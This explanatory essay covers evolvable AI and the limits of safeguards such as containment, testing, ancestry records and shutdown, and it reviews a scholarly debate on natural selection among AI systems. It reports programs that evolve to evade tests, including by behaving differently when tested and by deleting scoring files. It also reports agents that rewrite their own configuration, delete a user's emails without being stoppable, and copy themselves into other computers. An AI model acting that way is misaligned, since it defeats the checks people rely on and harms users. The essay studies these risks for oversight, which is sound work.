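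Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 self-copying programs, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are harmful. The researcher removes 99 of the harmful programs but misses one. That program takes processor time from its neighbours, so the number of harmful programs doubles each generation while the acceptable programs only replace themselves. After *n* generations, harmful programs make up 2ⁿ / (900 + 2ⁿ) of the population.

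| Generation | Acceptable programs | Harmful programs | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 900 | 32 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 900 | 1,024 | 53% |
| 15 | 900 | 32,768 | 97% |

The calculation assumes steady doubling, no new mutations and no accidents, but a single program might easily disappear early by chance. It doesn't require unlimited memory, because deleting programs at random to keep the population at a fixed size would leave the average shares about the same.

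The most important assumption is that the offspring inherit whatever let the first harmful program pass the test. If that program had passed by luck, the test would still remove 99 per cent of harmful programs in each generation. Their numbers would fall even though they double each time, since removing just over half would be enough. But if the ability to pass is inherited, every remaining harmful program has it, so the same test that caught 99 per cent at the start now catches none.

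Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) applies the comparison to AI systems that can evolve. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the paper's argument that imperfect containment selects most strongly for ways to evade it. This can happen without any program intending to deceive anyone, as it did when Ofria's organisms in Avida evolved to behave differently in his test environment.

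Evolution can adapt to a test only if programs differ in some inherited way that affects whether they pass, and if the result affects which programs are copied. A researcher can therefore prevent adaptation to one test by saving it until the run is over. But a researcher who discards the failures and starts new runs until something passes is again selecting for programs that pass the test, though much more slowly.

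### What each safeguard depends on

Containment limits what a program can reach or change. Its great advantage is that people need to understand only the boundary, not the program. But they must know every way across it, and evolved systems have often used connections that nobody had considered. Thompson's circuit depended on cells with no path to its output, and one of GenProg's candidates deleted the files used to score it. People also usually have to relax containment before a program is very useful, as in Ray's plan to run Tierra's offspring directly on customers' machines. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks to arise when agents evolved in a simulation moved into a real world that differed from it.

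Limits on copying are easiest to enforce for physical machines. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) considered robots that reproduce and evolve outside a simulation, and thought the first were likely within a decade. They proposed that only a central facility should be able to build new robots, so that its staff could count them, limit daily production and test each one before release. The staff would have to know everything a robot needs to reproduce, and to control the supply of at least one essential part. This is realistic for robots, which need motors and batteries, but a program needs only memory and a computer that will run it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest digitally signing each variant of a powerful agent so that its developer can revoke it later. A revoked variant would still run on any machine that doesn't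 check signatures.

Repeated testing finds only the failures that somebody has thought to test for, and running a dangerous candidate may do damage. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a research exercise in which a search must find as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The search has to predict from earlier candidates whether an untried one will crash, and these predictions are least reliable for the most original candidates. Eiben and colleagues would avoid the danger by inspecting a robot's genotype before building the robot. This requires working out from the genotype what the robot will do, which is often the hardest part.

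A record of a program's ancestors lets people trace a harmful trait and return to an earlier version, as Zhang and colleagues could with the Darwin Gödel Machine. But people have to know what to record. For AI agents, Rana and Singh would include prompts, stored memories, tools and merged models, all of which later versions can inherit. Ancestry is harder to follow when a system has borrowed parts from many others, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, expect such borrowing to be common in AI. Someone also has to read the record. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and that nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks.

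With human selection, a person looks at the candidates and chooses which to copy. This is slow, and the person must be able to recognise harmful behaviour on sight. One of Sims's runs tested about 24,000 creatures for ten simulated seconds each, so watching them all at normal speed would take about 67 hours. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model on people's preferences to guide the search, but evolution could exploit errors in the model, as it could with any other score. People make exploitable errors too. Eiben and colleagues worry that robots with big eyes or charming movements might get extra energy, or avoid being switched off, because their owners had grown fond of them.

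Stopping a system requires little understanding of how it works, but people must notice the problem in time and know where every copy is. In the example above, harmful programs make up 3.4 per cent of the population after five generations. Even if an inspector could recognise a harmful program by studying it closely, checking 20 programs at random would give only about a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one. After five more generations, most of the programs are harmful.

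The stop command also has to work when people need it. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails after the software that condensed its working memory had dropped an instruction to ask first. The user could not stop it remotely. Trained agents that had not been evolved also exceeded their authorised scope on other occasions in 2026, so the problem is not limited to evolved agents. Rana and Singh would require developers to test shutdown under unfamiliar conditions before releasing an agent.

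### Foxes, bees and an antenna

People have long controlled animals they didn't understand. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour alone, but points out that dog breeders judged dogs this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a breeding experiment that produced tame foxes in only 30 generations.

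They also give two examples of failure. An attempt to increase honey production led to the aggressive hybrids known as killer bees, and cane toads released in Australia to control pests caused great ecological damage without solving the pest problem. The people involved didn't understand the underlying biology in any of these cases. The difference is that the fox breeders decided which animals had offspring, whereas the bees and toads bred on their own. Boudry's Human Progress article *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication by this kind of control, and classes house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised. So the history of breeding suggests that people can manage without a full explanation, but only while they control reproduction.

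Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with animal breeding is too reassuring even for AI systems whose reproduction people control. They argue that breeders have mostly selected for traits such as coat colour or milk, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control. This is only partly right, because breeders also selected directly for tameness, which matters a great deal for control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about an agent that can run commands and use the internet.

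Unpredictable programs also differ from unpredictable animals in the scale of harm they can cause. A dog that unexpectedly turns dangerous can injure a few people, but other dogs of the same breed may be safe. A fault in a program is present in every copy, and the same event may trigger it in all of them at once.

Evolved designs can be safe to use even if nobody can explain every detail. In 2006 NASA launched the Space Technology 5 satellites, which carried antennas that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. The antennas looked like bent paper clips, and an engineer would probably not have drawn one. But engineers didn't need to know the reason for each bend, because they could build an antenna and measure whether its signal strength in each direction met the requirements at the frequencies the satellites would use.

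However, an antenna is unusually easy to verify. Its signal strength changes smoothly with direction, so measurements at 10 and 12 degrees are a good guide to the strength at 11. It also has no memory and doesn't evolve further after launch. A program is harder to verify because it can handle a million inputs correctly and do something completely different with the next one.

Testing can still put an upper limit on how often a program is likely to fail. If testers try it *n* times, in situations chosen at random from those it will meet in use, and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 successful tests, they can be fairly sure it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. But if people use it a million times a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. This might be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but not for catastrophic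 failures. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) likewise objects to judging complex systems by their outward behaviour, because rare catastrophic failures are easy to miss. The calculation also assumes that neither the program nor the way people use it changes after the tests.

### Selection among AI systems

Some researchers think natural selection could act on AI systems even if nobody deliberately evolves them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to Boudry and Friederich, he relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that matter. AI systems differ from one another, companies keep and copy the successful ones, and new systems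 inherit features from old ones.

Hendrycks concluded that competition would favour "selfish" systems, which gain influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, calls AIs selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems, because people then have less control over how those systems work.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. AI developers make large planned changes, copy ideas from competitors and select for qualities such as obedience. Tame foxes also meet all three conditions, yet selection made them less aggressive. Whether selection favours dangerous AI therefore depends on what companies and users reward, which the three conditions don't determine. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that advanced systems could be a grave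 danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people choose what to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios like Tierra, where selection arises without them. They see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the second kind. Boudry objects that its agents became parents mainly by doing well on tests that people had chosen, and he is right about that experiment.

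Müller and colleagues' case is stronger for AI models that anyone can download. Thousands of people can modify and copy these, and some will favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. Boudry regards this as breeding by many people with different preferences, rather than blind selection. That may well be right, but it matters little for oversight, because nobody has the authority to stop all those breeders, and they may spread traits they haven't noticed.

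Both sides want to ban the release of self-copying agents into the wild. They disagree mainly about how close current AI is to evolving without human control. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this isn't yet evolution, which would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and keep reproducing for many generations outside anyone's control.

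Such programs wouldn't need human-level intelligence to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of a paper by Müller and colleagues, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates much more complex animals. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete, because selection would favour systems that could exploit any gap.

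Boudry expects a long contest instead, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is a fair argument against assuming the worst, but a fungal disease has probably driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction, and a contest can do great harm even if everyone survives it. Boudry and Friederich also note that most computer viruses don't mutate, so the record of antivirus software may be a poor guide to programs that do.

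The two sides also disagree about how much to do before the evidence is clear. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that excessive caution also does harm, and blames it for deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. Complete central control over copying would be a precaution with a serious drawback, since it would seem to rule out publishing models for anyone to download.

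Rana and Singh propose an easier first step, which is to check whether a system could become a lineage at all. They would ask whether it can create new copies, whether changes persist in those copies, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what the system can reach in the outside world. A chatbot that always runs the same model and keeps no memory has hardly any of these properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine had all of them, but its access to the outside world was tightly restricted. Rana and Singh would also ban agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision, and a regulator could start enforcing those bans now. They don't say how much inheritance or variation is too much, so a regulator would still have to decide that for systems that obey the bans.
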